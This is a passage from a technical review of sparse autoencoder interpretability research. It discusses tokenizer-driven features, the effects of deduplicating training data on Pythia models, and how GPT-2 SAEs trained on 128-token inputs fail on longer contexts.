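On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, SAEs with the table reached the same reconstruction quality with about 25% fewer active features. Across layers 5 to 11, they matched the final scores of ordinary SAEs six to ten times sooner. In Pythia-1.4B, replacing the layer 12 activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's cross-entropy by 4.5% when the SAE had the table and 7.6% when it didn't. At layer 20, the increases were 12.1% and 15.5%. The Pythia SAEs had trained on only 70 million tokens, so the gap might narrow with longer training.

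Fewer than 5% of the features now responded to any single token, although this count included only strong activations and may not be comparable with the 76%. Dooms and Wilhelm also scored 20 features per SAE from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning), without knowing which SAE each came from. With the table, the average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK SAEs and from 1.1 to 2.9 for L1 SAEs. But RES-JB scored 2.5 without a table, so other training details also matter. Dooms and Wilhelm also report that a mistake left the L1 version's table untrained in the main comparison.

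The table moves information about token identity out of the dictionary, so nobody will mistake that information for a discovery. The analysis still depends on the tokenizer just as much, because the table has one row per BPE token.

### Feeding single characters to a BPE model

It is hard to tell from ordinary text whether a feature follows a token or a word, because "recipe" is always the same token. Splitting the word into characters is one way to separate the two. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three BPE-trained models questions split into single-character tokens, without further training.

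The paper tests whether the models put the words back together by comparing the residual stream at each character with the model's own input embeddings and listing the five best-matching tokens. In "What is natural gas?", for example, "natural" counts as recovered if it appears on the list at any character position. A layer's recovery score is the share of the question's distinct ordinary tokens that it recovers. The table shows the results on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions.

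| Model | Accuracy with ordinary tokens | Change with characters (points) | Highest recovery score of any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.8% | −3.5 | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.6% | −2.3 | 53.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88.6% | −35.8 | 69.9% |

Gemma recovered most words in its early layers, and its score stayed high in later layers. Llama recovered about a quarter of the words early and most of the rest in its middle to late layers, where its score rose sharply. A stricter measure, which counts a word only if it is recovered at the positions of its own letters, gave slightly lower scores but the same pattern.

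A readable word need not be one the model uses, so Yang and colleagues also removed the recovered words. For a token with output vector w, they changed the residual stream h at the positions of its letters:

h ← h − ⟨h, w⟩w

If w has length one, this deletes exactly the part of h that points along w. Doing this from an early layer onwards cut accuracy substantially, while starting late had little effect. In Llama, removing the quarter of words recovered early caused most of the accuracy loss. But starting early also edits more layers, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the starting layer.

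In a second intervention, which is easier to interpret, Yang and colleagues blocked attention among the letters of "France" in "What is the capital of France?" The model needs this attention to combine the letters into a word. The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, with "Rome" at 0.17 and "Berlin" at 0.12. Apparently, the model still had the information that the question was about a capital, but not which country it was about. Blocking attention among the letters of a word in the first five layers also lowered the recovery scores of all three models.

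Word recovery can't fully explain why some models handle character-level input well. Qwen recovered about half the words and lost 2.3 points, while Llama recovered more and lost 35.8. Qwen's recovery score was 0.39 for tokens of five or more characters, compared with 0.86 for two-character tokens. The relationship is more regular within a model family, as Qwen2.5 1.5B had weaker early recovery than the 7B model and lost 24.5 points.

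### Where a label stops applying

Yang and colleagues didn't use SAEs, but their results bear on any feature labelled using ordinary tokens. In Gemma, a middle-layer feature labelled "recipe" could plausibly still activate when the word is split into six letters, because the model has already recovered most words by then. In Llama, an early-layer feature with the same label would often not activate, because the model hasn't recovered the word by that layer. An evaluation on ordinary text can't show whether a feature represents the word *recipe* or just activates on the token *recipe*.

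The feature's activation frequency would also change. If the feature activates only at the last letter, it would be active on one of the word's six tokens, whereas before the word was a single token and the feature was active on it. An SAE with a lookup table would have a more basic problem, since at the last letter it would look up the vector for "e" instead of the vector for the whole word.

None of this shows what happens in a model trained on characters. Gemma recovers BPE tokens because it learned them in training, and a model never trained on them might group letters differently.

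### Averaging over longer passages

Surface features may be common because SAEs work on one token at a time. *Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by averaging activations over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens before the SAE encodes them. Averaging over a 32-token chunk shrinks anything present at only one position to a thirty-second of its size but keeps anything present throughout at full size.

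All the SAEs in the study were trained on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, with 65,536 features and the same billion tokens of text. Mean-Chunk reconstructs a chunk's own average activation. Cross-Chunk predicts the average activation of the neighbouring chunk, which the model processes separately, so wording that appears in only one of the two chunks helps little with the prediction. The two token-level baselines were BatchTopK, a version of TopK that lets the number of active features vary between inputs, and Temporal, whose training also rewards similar features on neighbouring tokens.

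A language model judge read ten passages that strongly activated each of 1,000 randomly chosen features. A feature counted as high-level if at least six passages shared a meaning or function and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, was enough to explain the pattern. On this test, 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features were high-level, compared with 17.2% of BatchTopK's. The rest aren't all surface features, because some have no clear pattern. In a search for passages that came from the same document but shared almost no words, Cross-Chunk put the right passage in its top five 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level SAE.

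The largest difference was for backtracking, where someone revises a plan after hitting an obstacle. Mean-Chunk's feature still detected 66% of the passages that contained no cue words such as "wait", while the two token-level SAEs detected under 5%.

These comparisons favour chunks in some ways. The judge doesn't get the activation values, so it can't tell which word in a passage a token-level feature responded to. The instructions for rewriting the backtracking passages also ruled out the words that had activated the token-level features. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the test is built around the baselines' anchor words, but argue that this reflects real searches, where the usual words may be missing.

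In one of their checks, they kept the BatchTopK features the same but averaged the feature strengths over 128-token chunks and reset the detection threshold. The backtracking feature's false positive rate on passages with cue words but no backtracking fell by 24 percentage points, but its miss rate on the original backtracking passages rose by 31 points. Some of what looks like a property of the dictionary therefore comes from how an analyst combines feature strengths across positions.

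The doubling from 17.2% to 34.8% is still good evidence that the unit of analysis affects how many surface features an SAE learns. It can't show what the tokenizer contributes, because every SAE in the study used the same model and the same tokens. The larger unit also leaves less training data, since the same text gave the token-level SAEs a billion vectors and the chunk-level SAEs about five million.

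### Dictionaries for models without BPE

Board game data contains no word fragments. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs on each of two models, one for Othello and one for chess. Each token in the Othello model is the square on which a player places a disc. Many of the SAE features still reflected surface properties such as the presence of certain tokens, so BPE can't be the only source of such features.

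The rules of the game also provide a list of facts that a good dictionary should contain, such as "there is a black disc on this square". Karvonen and colleagues measured how well dictionaries capture these facts in two ways. For coverage, they took the feature that best detects each fact and averaged these features' F1 scores, which penalize both misses and false alarms. For board reconstruction, they used only features that are right at least 95% of the time when active, and measured how well these features together recover the whole board. As a baseline, they trained SAEs on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about the game.

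| Othello model | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE, trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained model | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The untrained network gets more than half the trained network's score on coverage but almost nothing on reconstruction. A researcher who reported only coverage would conclude that much of the dictionary's success comes from the input.

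The closest evidence for ordinary language comes from *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which compares models that read bytes (one per character in plain English) with models that use a 49,152-token vocabulary. When the one-billion-parameter byte model copied a string of words, attention in its middle layers concentrated on a few positions near the ends of words, even when all the spaces were removed. The model seems to collect information about a group of letters at one position.

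A further test averaged the activations within such groups, leaving about a quarter as many positions, and ran layers 21 to 27 of the byte model's 28 layers on only the averages. Performance stayed close to normal, but the same averaging badly damaged the subword model at almost every depth. An SAE trained on those layers of the byte model might therefore find features for groups of letters, though the groups need not match BPE tokens.

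The two models differ in more than their tokenizers. The byte model also has learned vectors for short sequences of bytes, a wider window for combining neighbouring positions, and a special first phase of training. The byte-sequence vectors would complicate an SAE study, since they supply common letter sequences at the input.

### A matched comparison

No published study appears to have trained SAEs on both a byte- or character-level model and a BPE model with the same text and architecture. Suitable models exist, since Altıntaş and colleagues released all 14 of theirs, including one that reads bytes and one that uses GPT-2's tokenizer.

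The byte and BPE models can't have both the same text and the same compute. A typical subword token covers about four bytes, so a byte model processes roughly four times as many positions for the same text. *Byte Language Models* reports that byte models had the lower loss at equal size, while subword models had the lower loss at equal compute. A careful experiment would include one byte model matched to the BPE model on text and another matched on compute. The 14 released models were all trained on the same number of tokens, so they come closer to being matched on compute.

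The SAEs' features then need a common unit, and spans of characters would serve. For each occurrence w of a word, take the highest strength that feature i reaches anywhere within it:

sᵢ(w) = max zᵢ(t), over all positions t in w

"Recipe" might be one position in the BPE model and six in the byte model, but it gets one score per feature in both. Features from the two dictionaries match if their scores rise and fall together across the same text. The scores also allow a direct measure of how far a feature depends on spelling:

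Rᵢ = variance of the average sᵢ for each distinct word / total variance of sᵢ

R is 1 if the feature's strength depends only on the current word, and close to 0 if it depends only on the context. Comparing the distributions of R in the two dictionaries would show whether the BPE model has more features tied to particular strings.

A feature has more chances to reach a high value over six positions than over one, so the thresholds need separate calibration. An SAE with 32 active features per position can use up to 32 on "recipe" in the model where the word takes one position, and up to 192 where it takes six. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) compares different types of SAE on an Othello model after bringing them close to the same average of about 219 active features. Here it would make sense to match the number per character as well as per position. SAEs trained on the same model with different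 seeds disagree on some features, so each model needs at least two SAEs. Each model also needs a version with random weights as a baseline.

The BPE model also learns some information about characters. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (2026) reports that BPE models reached 58.2% accuracy on a dataset where the researchers had expected about 50%, and concludes that some of the models' character information comes from the way BPE splits words. Features for spelling could therefore appear in both dictionaries.

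Dooms and Wilhelm's explanation applies to any unit whose frequencies are very uneven, so it predicts that a byte-level dictionary would also fill up with common strings, perhaps "the" and "ing". If features for whole words such as "told" appeared in both dictionaries, but features for fragments such as "Ste" appeared only in the BPE dictionary, the fragment features would be the part that describes the tokenizer.

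## Repeated text in the training data

A string can be common in a text collection because people use it constantly, like "of the", or because the collection contains many copies of the same passage. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found that one 61-word sentence about wedding design appears 61,036 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. Deduplication removes such copies. Nearly all the evidence on its effects comes from deduplicating a language model's training data, which changes the model itself.

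### Exact and near copies

Lee and colleagues removed repeated text with two methods. The exact method finds any run of at least 50 tokens that occurs in more than one document and deletes it from one of them. Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so they joined the whole collection into one sequence and sorted all its suffixes alphabetically. For "banana", the sorted suffixes are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Suffixes that begin with the same passage end up next to each other, as "ana" and "anana" do here, so a single pass through the list finds the repeated passages.

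Exact matching can miss documents that come from the same template. C4 contains two flight advertisements that differ only in details such as dates and places: one is for Halifax to Basel, the other for Maui to Dubrovnik. Near-deduplication catches such pairs by comparing the sets A and B of all five-token sequences in each document:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A technique called MinHash estimates this overlap from short signatures, without comparing the full documents. With the settings Lee and colleagues chose, a pair becomes a candidate with probability

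P = 1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The probability that two texts become candidate duplicates is 99.5% for an overlap of 0.8, about 30% for 0.7 and under 2% for 0.6. Candidates count as duplicates if one can be turned into the other by editing less than a fifth of the tokens.

The two methods can find very different amounts of repetition in the same collection. In C4, 3.04% of documents were near copies, while 7.18% of tokens belonged to an exact repeat. In a benchmark made of single sentences, 4.86% of documents were near copies, but only 0.76% of tokens belonged to an exact repeat, because most sentences are shorter than 50 tokens. C4 still contained these copies after an earlier deduplication with a simpler method. A reader told only that a text was deduplicated therefore knows little about which copies remain.

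### Induction heads

The best evidence that repeated text affects a model's internal mechanisms concerns induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If a tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", then when "urs" appears a second time, an induction head attends to the "ley" that followed the first "urs" and makes "ley" more likely as the next token. This requires two heads in different layers. The head in the earlier layer records at each position which token came before, and the induction head in the later layer searches those records for a match with the current token.

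Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, use a standard measure called the prefix-matching score. They give the model a random sequence of L tokens twice in a row and compute

PS = (1/L) Σ α(i, i − L + 1), for i from L + 1 to 2L

where α(i, j) is the head's attention from position i to position j. With L = 50, the token at position 51 repeats the one at position 1, so an induction head should attend to position 2. Random tokens ensure that the model can't succeed by remembering a familiar phrase.

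Induction heads need some repetition to form. Aoyama and colleagues trained small models on web text and varied the share of training inputs in which a pair of adjacent tokens occurs more than once. The heads became stronger as the share rose, and they did not form at a share of 30%. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), a study of which training examples strengthen induction heads, reports that the selected examples had a larger effect than control texts containing the same repeated pairs and triples, so repeated pairs aren't the whole explanation.

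This is repetition within one input. Deduplication targets repetition across documents, which can have the opposite effect.

### A small share of text, repeated many times

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained transformers of many sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In a typical run, 90% of the tokens came from text the model saw once and 10% from a small sample repeated many times. They varied the sample's size, which changed the number of repeats, and its share of the training tokens.

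"Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data" expresses the damage from repeated text as a loss of effective model size, which is the size of a model trained without repeats that performs equally well. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 0.1% of the data was repeated about 100 times. Its performance on new text fell nearly to that of a 340-million-parameter model, although 90% of its training text was unique.

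Hernandez and colleagues suggest that memorizing the sample uses up capacity the model needs for everything else. Their rough arithmetic shows why training would favor this trade. The 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and a model half its size about 2.2. If the larger model memorizes the repeated tenth perfectly and becomes as bad as the smaller one on the rest, its average training loss is

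0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly better than 2.0, so the training loss improves while the model gets worse at predicting new text.

The damage depends strongly on the number of repeats. With few repeats, the model doesn't see the sample often enough to memorize it. With very many, the sample is so small that memorizing it takes little capacity. Hernandez and colleagues fitted the range in which the damage is at least half its maximum. For a model with N parameters, it runs from about

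4.2 × 10⁶ · N^(−0.56) to 5.1 × 10⁷ · N^(−0.50)

repeats. For 800 million parameters, that is roughly 40 to 1,800.

Repeated training text harmed copying far more than general performance. The copying test used an input that repeated the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times. When repeated text made up 3% of training and was repeated the most damaging number of times, effective model size fell by a factor of 3 on this test but by at most 1.15 on ordinary text. In the worst-affected models, performance did not improve with more copies of the paragraph in the input.

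The evidence about the induction heads is weaker. The paper reports the corresponding loss on the prefix-matching score as a factor of 1.47 in one place and 2 in another. Repeated data reduced this score disproportionately only when the repeated share was small, but it reduced copying disproportionately at every share tested. In a two-layer model, small enough to inspect token by token, the clearest example was the made-up word "unDursleyish". After "unDurs", the model trained without repeats gave "ley" a probability of 68%, and the model trained with repeats gave it 0.4%. But the second model did slightly better on a few other names, and Hernandez and colleagues couldn't establish whether its induction head was less active or other heads were interfering.

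If a circuit study finds weak induction heads, the training text could thus be the cause. Repetition doesn't always have the same effect, though. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) cites work in which repeated training data made new abilities emerge sooner.

### Two versions of Pythia

Few researchers can train their own models with and without duplicated text, but the Pythia models appear to offer this comparison. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes models of eight sizes, each trained once on a text collection called the Pile and once on a copy with near-duplicates removed. The two versions of each size have the same architecture and were trained on the same number of tokens.

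| | Standard | Deduplicated |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the text | 334 billion tokens | 207 billion tokens |
| Tokens processed in training | 300 billion | 300 billion |
| Passes through the text | 0.90 | 1.45 |
| Tokens from a second pass | None | About 93 billion |

The deduplicated text ran out before training ended, so almost a third of the deduplicated model's training text was repeated. That model trained on nearly half of its collection twice, while the standard model trained on duplicates wherever the Pile contained them. Both models therefore trained on repeated text, in different patterns, and comparing them does not show how a model trained without repetition would differ.

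The mix of text probably differs between the versions too. According to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), the Pile deliberately includes its higher-quality parts more often. Removing copies would undo some of this weighting, so a difference in results could come from less repetition or from a smaller share of the favored sources.

A researcher can avoid the second pass by using an earlier checkpoint. *MoPe* (2023), a study of privacy attacks, used the checkpoint after one pass through the deduplicated text. At about 2.1 million tokens per step, that pass ends near step 98,000 of 143,000, and the standard model has a checkpoint at the same step. Comparing these two checkpoints would remove the second pass but not the difference in data mix. Biderman and colleagues also suggest comparing checkpoints just before and after the second pass begins. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) points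 out that the second pass can cut the same documents into different input sequences, so even this comparison does not isolate exact repetition.

### Small differences and a null result

Biderman and colleagues found that deduplication did not clearly improve scores on ordinary benchmarks, and they saw no sign that the second pass lowered them. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) rates the deduplicated models as perhaps slightly better.

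Deduplication should affect memorization most. Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorized passages ten times less often. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) gave the Pythia models 32 tokens from a training sequence and counted the sequence as memorized if the model reproduced the next 32 exactly. The models trained on deduplicated text memorized only slightly less. They suggest that the second pass over that text may have offset the benefit, but their measure also differs from that of Lee and colleagues, who counted memorized text in unprompted output.

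The replication succeeded on the main question, which was whether small models can predict which sequences a large one will memorize. The standard 70M model had memorized 19.7% of the sequences that the 12B model memorized, and the standard 6.9B model had memorized 79.5%. In the deduplicated versions, the figures were 21.8% and 80.7%. The conclusion that small models miss most of what large ones memorize therefore holds for both versions.

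Vera Zúñiga (September 2026) asks, in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, whether language models get stuck in loops because of their training text or because of something in the trained network, such as copying circuits. The test starts from two random tokens, adds the model's most probable next token, and repeats this using only the latest two tokens. Some runs end up repeating one token forever, often a line break. Out of 96 starts, this happened 44 times in the standard 410M model and 41 times in the one trained on deduplicated data. Both models fell into the same category, which is a null result.

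The measure can detect differences between models. In two transformers of similar size, both trained on the Pile, 43% of starts got stuck in Pythia-160M and 5% in GPT-Neo-125M. But the measure depends on the two-token window, and with a 16-token window the stuck runs disappeared in four of the six models tested.

Vera Zúñiga gives two reasons not to read much into the null result. One is the second pass over the data. The other is that duplicates do serious damage only within a certain range of repeats, according to Hernandez and colleagues. For a model with 410 million parameters, they fitted a range of about 60 to 2,500 repeats, although they trained on a third as many tokens as Pythia. A second pass adds only one repeat. Lee and colleagues found that most groups of near copies in C4 contained just two documents. If the Pile is similar, most of its duplicates are also outside the range,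 and both explanations of looping predict little difference between the two models.

*How much of an LLM-generated clinical corpus is actually new?* (2026) compares text encoders trained further on raw or deduplicated clinical text with the same token budget. The raw text was 79% redundant. Encoders trained on the deduplicated text scored 0.029 higher on F1 in a test on disease names, averaged over three seeds, and they scored higher at all three training lengths. These scores measure performance, so they don't show whether the encoders' internal mechanisms differed.

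### A suffix in the model's name

The suffix "-deduped" may be the only sign of which Pythia version a study used. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* lists its Pythia models as "Pythia-70M-deduped/160M/1.4B/6.9B", which under the suite's naming rule means one deduplicated model and three standard ones. The paper discloses the mix, but readers can easily miss that the smallest model differs from the others in training data as well as size.

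Nicolini, Staiano and colleagues (2024), in *The Garden of Forking Paths*, also used Pythia models trained on different versions of the Pile. They tracked the models' weights during training and saw the weights split abruptly into two groups, after about 80,000 steps in the 70M model and 105,000 in the 160M model. Because the 14M and 31M models had trained on the standard Pile and the larger ones on the deduplicated copy, they declined to infer from all four how the timing depends on model size.

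Even a complete model name can be ambiguous. According to the *Pythia-1B* model card, EleutherAI renamed every Pythia model in January 2023, and an older version of the suite is still available.

### The text that trains the SAE

An analyst can also deduplicate the text used to train an SAE. No published study appears to have compared SAEs trained on raw and deduplicated versions of the same text, and researchers don't always make clear which version they used. In their work on chunk-level SAEs, Wang and colleagues cite both the Pile and the deduplication paper for their billion training tokens, but these citations don't show whether they removed the duplicates.

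Repeated text may affect the features an SAE learns, because a passage that occurs thousands of times gives the SAE thousands of similar activations to reconstruct, much as frequent short strings do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists imbalanced training data among the reasons an SAE may learn several features for one concept. Removing duplicate documents could correct only part of the imbalance, because strings like "of the" would be just as common in the remaining documents.

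The closest experiment selects activations instead of documents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on small subsets of activations, chosen either at random, which keeps common activations common, or by farthest-point sampling. The second method repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen, so it tends to skip near copies. SAEs trained on random samples had better reconstructions, but those trained on farthest-point samples had features with better scores for automatic descriptions in 79% of matched comparisons. This suggests that thinning out similar activations can matter, but farthest-point sampling also favors unusually long activation vectors, which deduplicating text would not necessarily do.

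A direct test of deduplication would have to use the same number of training tokens with and without it, because deduplication shrinks the text. Ghosh and colleagues found that the number of tokens alone can greatly change which features an SAE learns. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched those learned from 500 million. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

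## Dictionaries trained on short inputs and used on long ones

An analyst can cut 300 million tokens of text into about 293,000 inputs of 1,024 tokens or 2.3 million inputs of 128. With the shorter inputs, the SAE is never trained on activations from beyond position 128. In Fu and colleagues' work on number probes, the context length used to train the language model mattered. Here the language model stays the same, and two researchers who tested the same SAEs on inputs of different lengths got very different results.

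### A release with good scores

In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Joseph Bloom (2024) released 12 SAEs for GPT-2 small, one for the residual stream entering each layer. The stream entering layer 0 contains only the embeddings. Dooms and Wilhelm later used the same SAEs, under the name RES-JB, to estimate how many features respond to single tokens.

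Each SAE has 24,576 features and was trained on 300 million tokens from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. GPT-2 small normally has a cross-entropy of about 3.3 on this text. Replacing the real activations with an SAE's reconstruction gave 3.32 at layer 0 and 3.57 at layer 11. One commenter objected that a rise of 0.3 is roughly the difference between Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B on the Pile. Bloom then suggested describing the scores as pretty good only relative to earlier results.

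The post lists the dictionary size, sparsity penalty, learning rate, dataset and number of training tokens, but not the context length, which was 128 tokens. Bloom's model card, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, gives the same settings and also omits the context length. The accompanying training report, *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, warns that scores measured against a zeroed residual stream are inflated, but its text doesn't mention the context length. Bloom had published the training code, so a reader who suspected that the context length mattered could presumably have looked there.

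### Two evaluations that disagreed

Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, tested two of the SAEs with separate evaluation code and posted the results in the comments under Bloom's post. Marks then repeated the test on OpenWebText, the dataset Bloom had used.

| | Bloom | Marks, first test | Marks, OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1: cross-entropy | 3.33 | 5.95 | 6.45 |
| Layer 1: variance explained | 98.4% | 92% | 95% |
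| Layer 1: active features per token | 14.7 | 17.5 | 15 |
| Layer 7: cross-entropy | 3.45 | 4.29 | 4.38 |
| Layer 7: variance explained | 93.1% | 82% | 86% |
| Layer 7: active features per token | 57.3 | 65.4 | 59.2 |

At a cross-entropy of 3.33, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely tokens, compared with 633 at a cross-entropy of 6.45. The other measures showed little sign of this difference. On OpenWebText, the layer 1 SAE still explained 95% of the variance, and the number of active features was almost the same as in Bloom's evaluation.

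Bloom and Marks first looked for a bug. Marks suspected that Bloom's average included padding, the filler tokens that bring short inputs up to a fixed length. Bloom suspected that Marks had used the wrong layer or different text, and put the chance of a simple bug at 80%. Marks checked the activations and switched to OpenWebText, but the layer 1 result got worse. Bloom then loaded one of Marks's own SAEs, got very bad scores, and blamed a difference in how the two programs handle an offset. That explanation was also wrong, because correcting for the difference helped with only some of the SAEs.

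They also found some smaller differences, none of which explained the gap in cross-entropy. Bloom had calculated the total variance without subtracting the mean activation. This can only make the denominator of the FVU larger and the score better, but correcting it changed little. Marks had checked which features were ever active on a sample of just 8,192 tokens, which would miss a feature that activates once in 10,000 tokens about 44% of the time. The two had also scaled the squared error differently.

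Logan Riggs, who co-wrote an early SAE paper with Cunningham and others, found the cause. Riggs got scores similar to Bloom's on the first 128 tokens of an input, but much worse scores after that. Bloom had evaluated the SAEs on inputs of 128 tokens, while Marks had used inputs of any length. When Marks limited the inputs to 128 tokens, the results matched Bloom's.

Both evaluations were therefore correct for the inputs they used. Marks was torn about which score a release should report. The SAEs performed well on the task they were trained for, but anyone who used them with GPT-2 on ordinary text would soon have problems. Marks suggested reporting the rise in cross-entropy both at the training length and at arbitrary lengths.

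### Errors by position and layer

Anders (2024) measured how far into an input the SAEs start to fail, in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*. Anders and Bloom ran 100,000 tokens of OpenWebText through GPT-2 small in inputs of 1,024 tokens, the longest the model accepts. At each position, they recorded the reconstruction error, the number of active features and how much cross-entropy rose when one layer's reconstruction replaced the real activations.

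All three measures stayed reasonable up to position 128 and then rose steeply, most of all in roughly layers 1 to 4. Anders had at first checked only positions that are powers of two, and everything above 128 looked terrible. At Riggs's suggestion, Anders then plotted every position and found that the last layer's SAE works fairly well up to about position 200, while the layer 0 SAE is good only up to the training length. The 100,000 tokens make up only about 98 inputs, so the exact position at which each SAE fails is uncertain.

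The first version of the cross-entropy plot seemed to show the model predicting better with an SAE's reconstruction than with its real activations. After a reader asked about this, Anders fixed a bug in the plotting script, but the corrected plot still shows the break after position 128. Unusually large activations can't be the cause of the break, because activations late in the input were slightly smaller than early ones.

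Input length changed which layers' SAEs looked best. Anders tested the SAEs on 1,000 questions from each of two benchmarks. In Lambada, the model predicts the next word of a fairly short passage. In the Children's Book Test, it reads 20 sentences and fills in a missing word in the next one.

| | Lambada (shorter inputs) | Children's Book Test (longer inputs) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small without an SAE | 26.6% correct | 41.9% correct |
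| With an early-layer SAE | Little change | About 0% correct |
| With a late-layer SAE | Clearly worse | About two-thirds of the original accuracy |

Bloom's original scores also favour the early layers. The early SAEs would seem to preserve more of the information the model uses than later ones if tested only on short inputs, and less if tested only on long inputs.

### Positional features at layer 0

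The failure is easiest to explain at layer 0. GPT-2 learned a separate vector for each of its 1,024 positions, and it adds this vector to the token's embedding. For token w at position i, the input to the layer 0 SAE is

x = t(w) + p(i)

where t(w) is the token's embedding and p(i) is the position's vector. An analyst can therefore calculate every possible input to this SAE by adding each token's embedding to each position's vector. Before the ReLU, the value of feature j is

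Eⱼ · t(w) + Eⱼ · p(i) + constant

where Eⱼ is the feature's row of the encoder matrix. Averaging a feature's strength over all tokens at each position shows how much it depends on position alone. Only about 50 of the 24,576 features are strongly positional. Most of them are active over a range of neighbouring positions. The SAE has fewer such features than positions because neighbouring position vectors are very similar, and the sparsity penalty discourages near-copies.

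Training covers only the first 128 positions, so it doesn't constrain the middle term at position 600. Suppose a feature for arrows gets −2 from the token "leep" and between −0.5 and 0.5 from each position up to 128, and the constant is zero. The feature stays off on "leep" throughout the training range. If position 600 contributes 2.5, the feature activates on "leep" there with a strength of 0.5. These numbers are invented, but the layer 0 SAE does have a feature for arrows such as "->" that also activates on "leep" late in an input.

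The positional features fail as well. Past position 128, features that normally mark early positions become active again, so the SAE represents a late position as an early one. The SAE also has no features for reconstructing the later position vectors, and its reconstruction error on them is larger than that of a random vector of similar norm. A little extra training on longer inputs might fix both problems.

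### Doubts about the later layers

Anders thinks the position vectors account for most of the error at layer 0 but doubts that they account for the error in later layers. Activations there are about ten times larger than at layer 0, so the original position vector is only a small part of what the later SAEs have to reconstruct.

This argument isn't decisive, because the model's layers can copy position information into their own outputs. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* (2025) gives some evidence that position affects SAE features throughout GPT-2 small. In all 12 layers, the average feature strength rose and fell in a regular wave along the input. The wave disappeared when the experimenter set the position vectors to zero or shuffled them. Both changes also made the language model worse, so they affected more than the wave. Neither shows that position causes the later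 SAEs' errors. The post also offers a speculative hypothesis that position features are active mainly in the early layers, which would fit the especially bad results in layers 1 to 4.

A commenter on Anders's post proposed a more direct test, adding the position vector back to the SAE's reconstruction to see whether the error goes away. Anders agreed that this would be valuable, but the discussion contains no result.

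### Models with rotary position encoding

Marks also checked an SAE for Pythia-70M-deduped, trained on inputs of up to 128 tokens, and found no break after position 128. Marks suggested that this might be because Pythia encodes positions differently from GPT-2, or because Marks's training inputs varied in length, with shorter ones padded to 128 tokens. The second explanation seems weaker, because inputs padded to 128 tokens still contain no later positions.

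Pythia uses rotary position encoding, which adds no position vector to the residual stream. Attention compares a query vector q at one position with a key vector k at another, and rotary encoding first rotates each by an amount that depends on its position. If Rᵢ is the rotation for position i, then

(Rᵢq) · (Rⱼk) = q · (Rⱼ₋ᵢk)

With relative position encodings such as rotary embeddings, the attention score for a given query q and key k depends only on the distance between their positions, so positions 600 and 605 give the same score as positions 10 and 15. An SAE trained on short inputs therefore doesn't encounter new position vectors in longer ones. The activations can still change for other reasons, for example because the model can draw on more earlier text.

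He, Shu and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test in *Llama Scope* on Llama 3.1 8B, which also uses rotary encoding. They trained SAEs on inputs of 1,024 tokens and tested them on 166 documents cut to 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active features rose from 50 to 55. The test documents came from a different collection than the training text, so length may not account for the whole increase. *Llama Scope* doesn't report cross-entropy for the long documents, and Marks's results show that it can worsen far more than the variance explained. Still, the SAEs' performance declined only mildly at eight times the training length, whereas GPT-2's early-layer SAEs failed soon after position 128.

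### Newer SAEs

Most current language models don't use learned position vectors like GPT-2's, so the same failure is less likely in their SAEs. But researchers still have to choose an input length, and recent papers vary in how fully they report that choice.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released SAEs for five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters in *Gemma Scope 2*. They calculated the main reconstruction scores on 2,048 inputs of 1,024 tokens each and reported no tests on longer inputs. Their paper describes in detail only the training choices that differ from the first Gemma Scope release, so readers have to consult the earlier report for the input length used in training.

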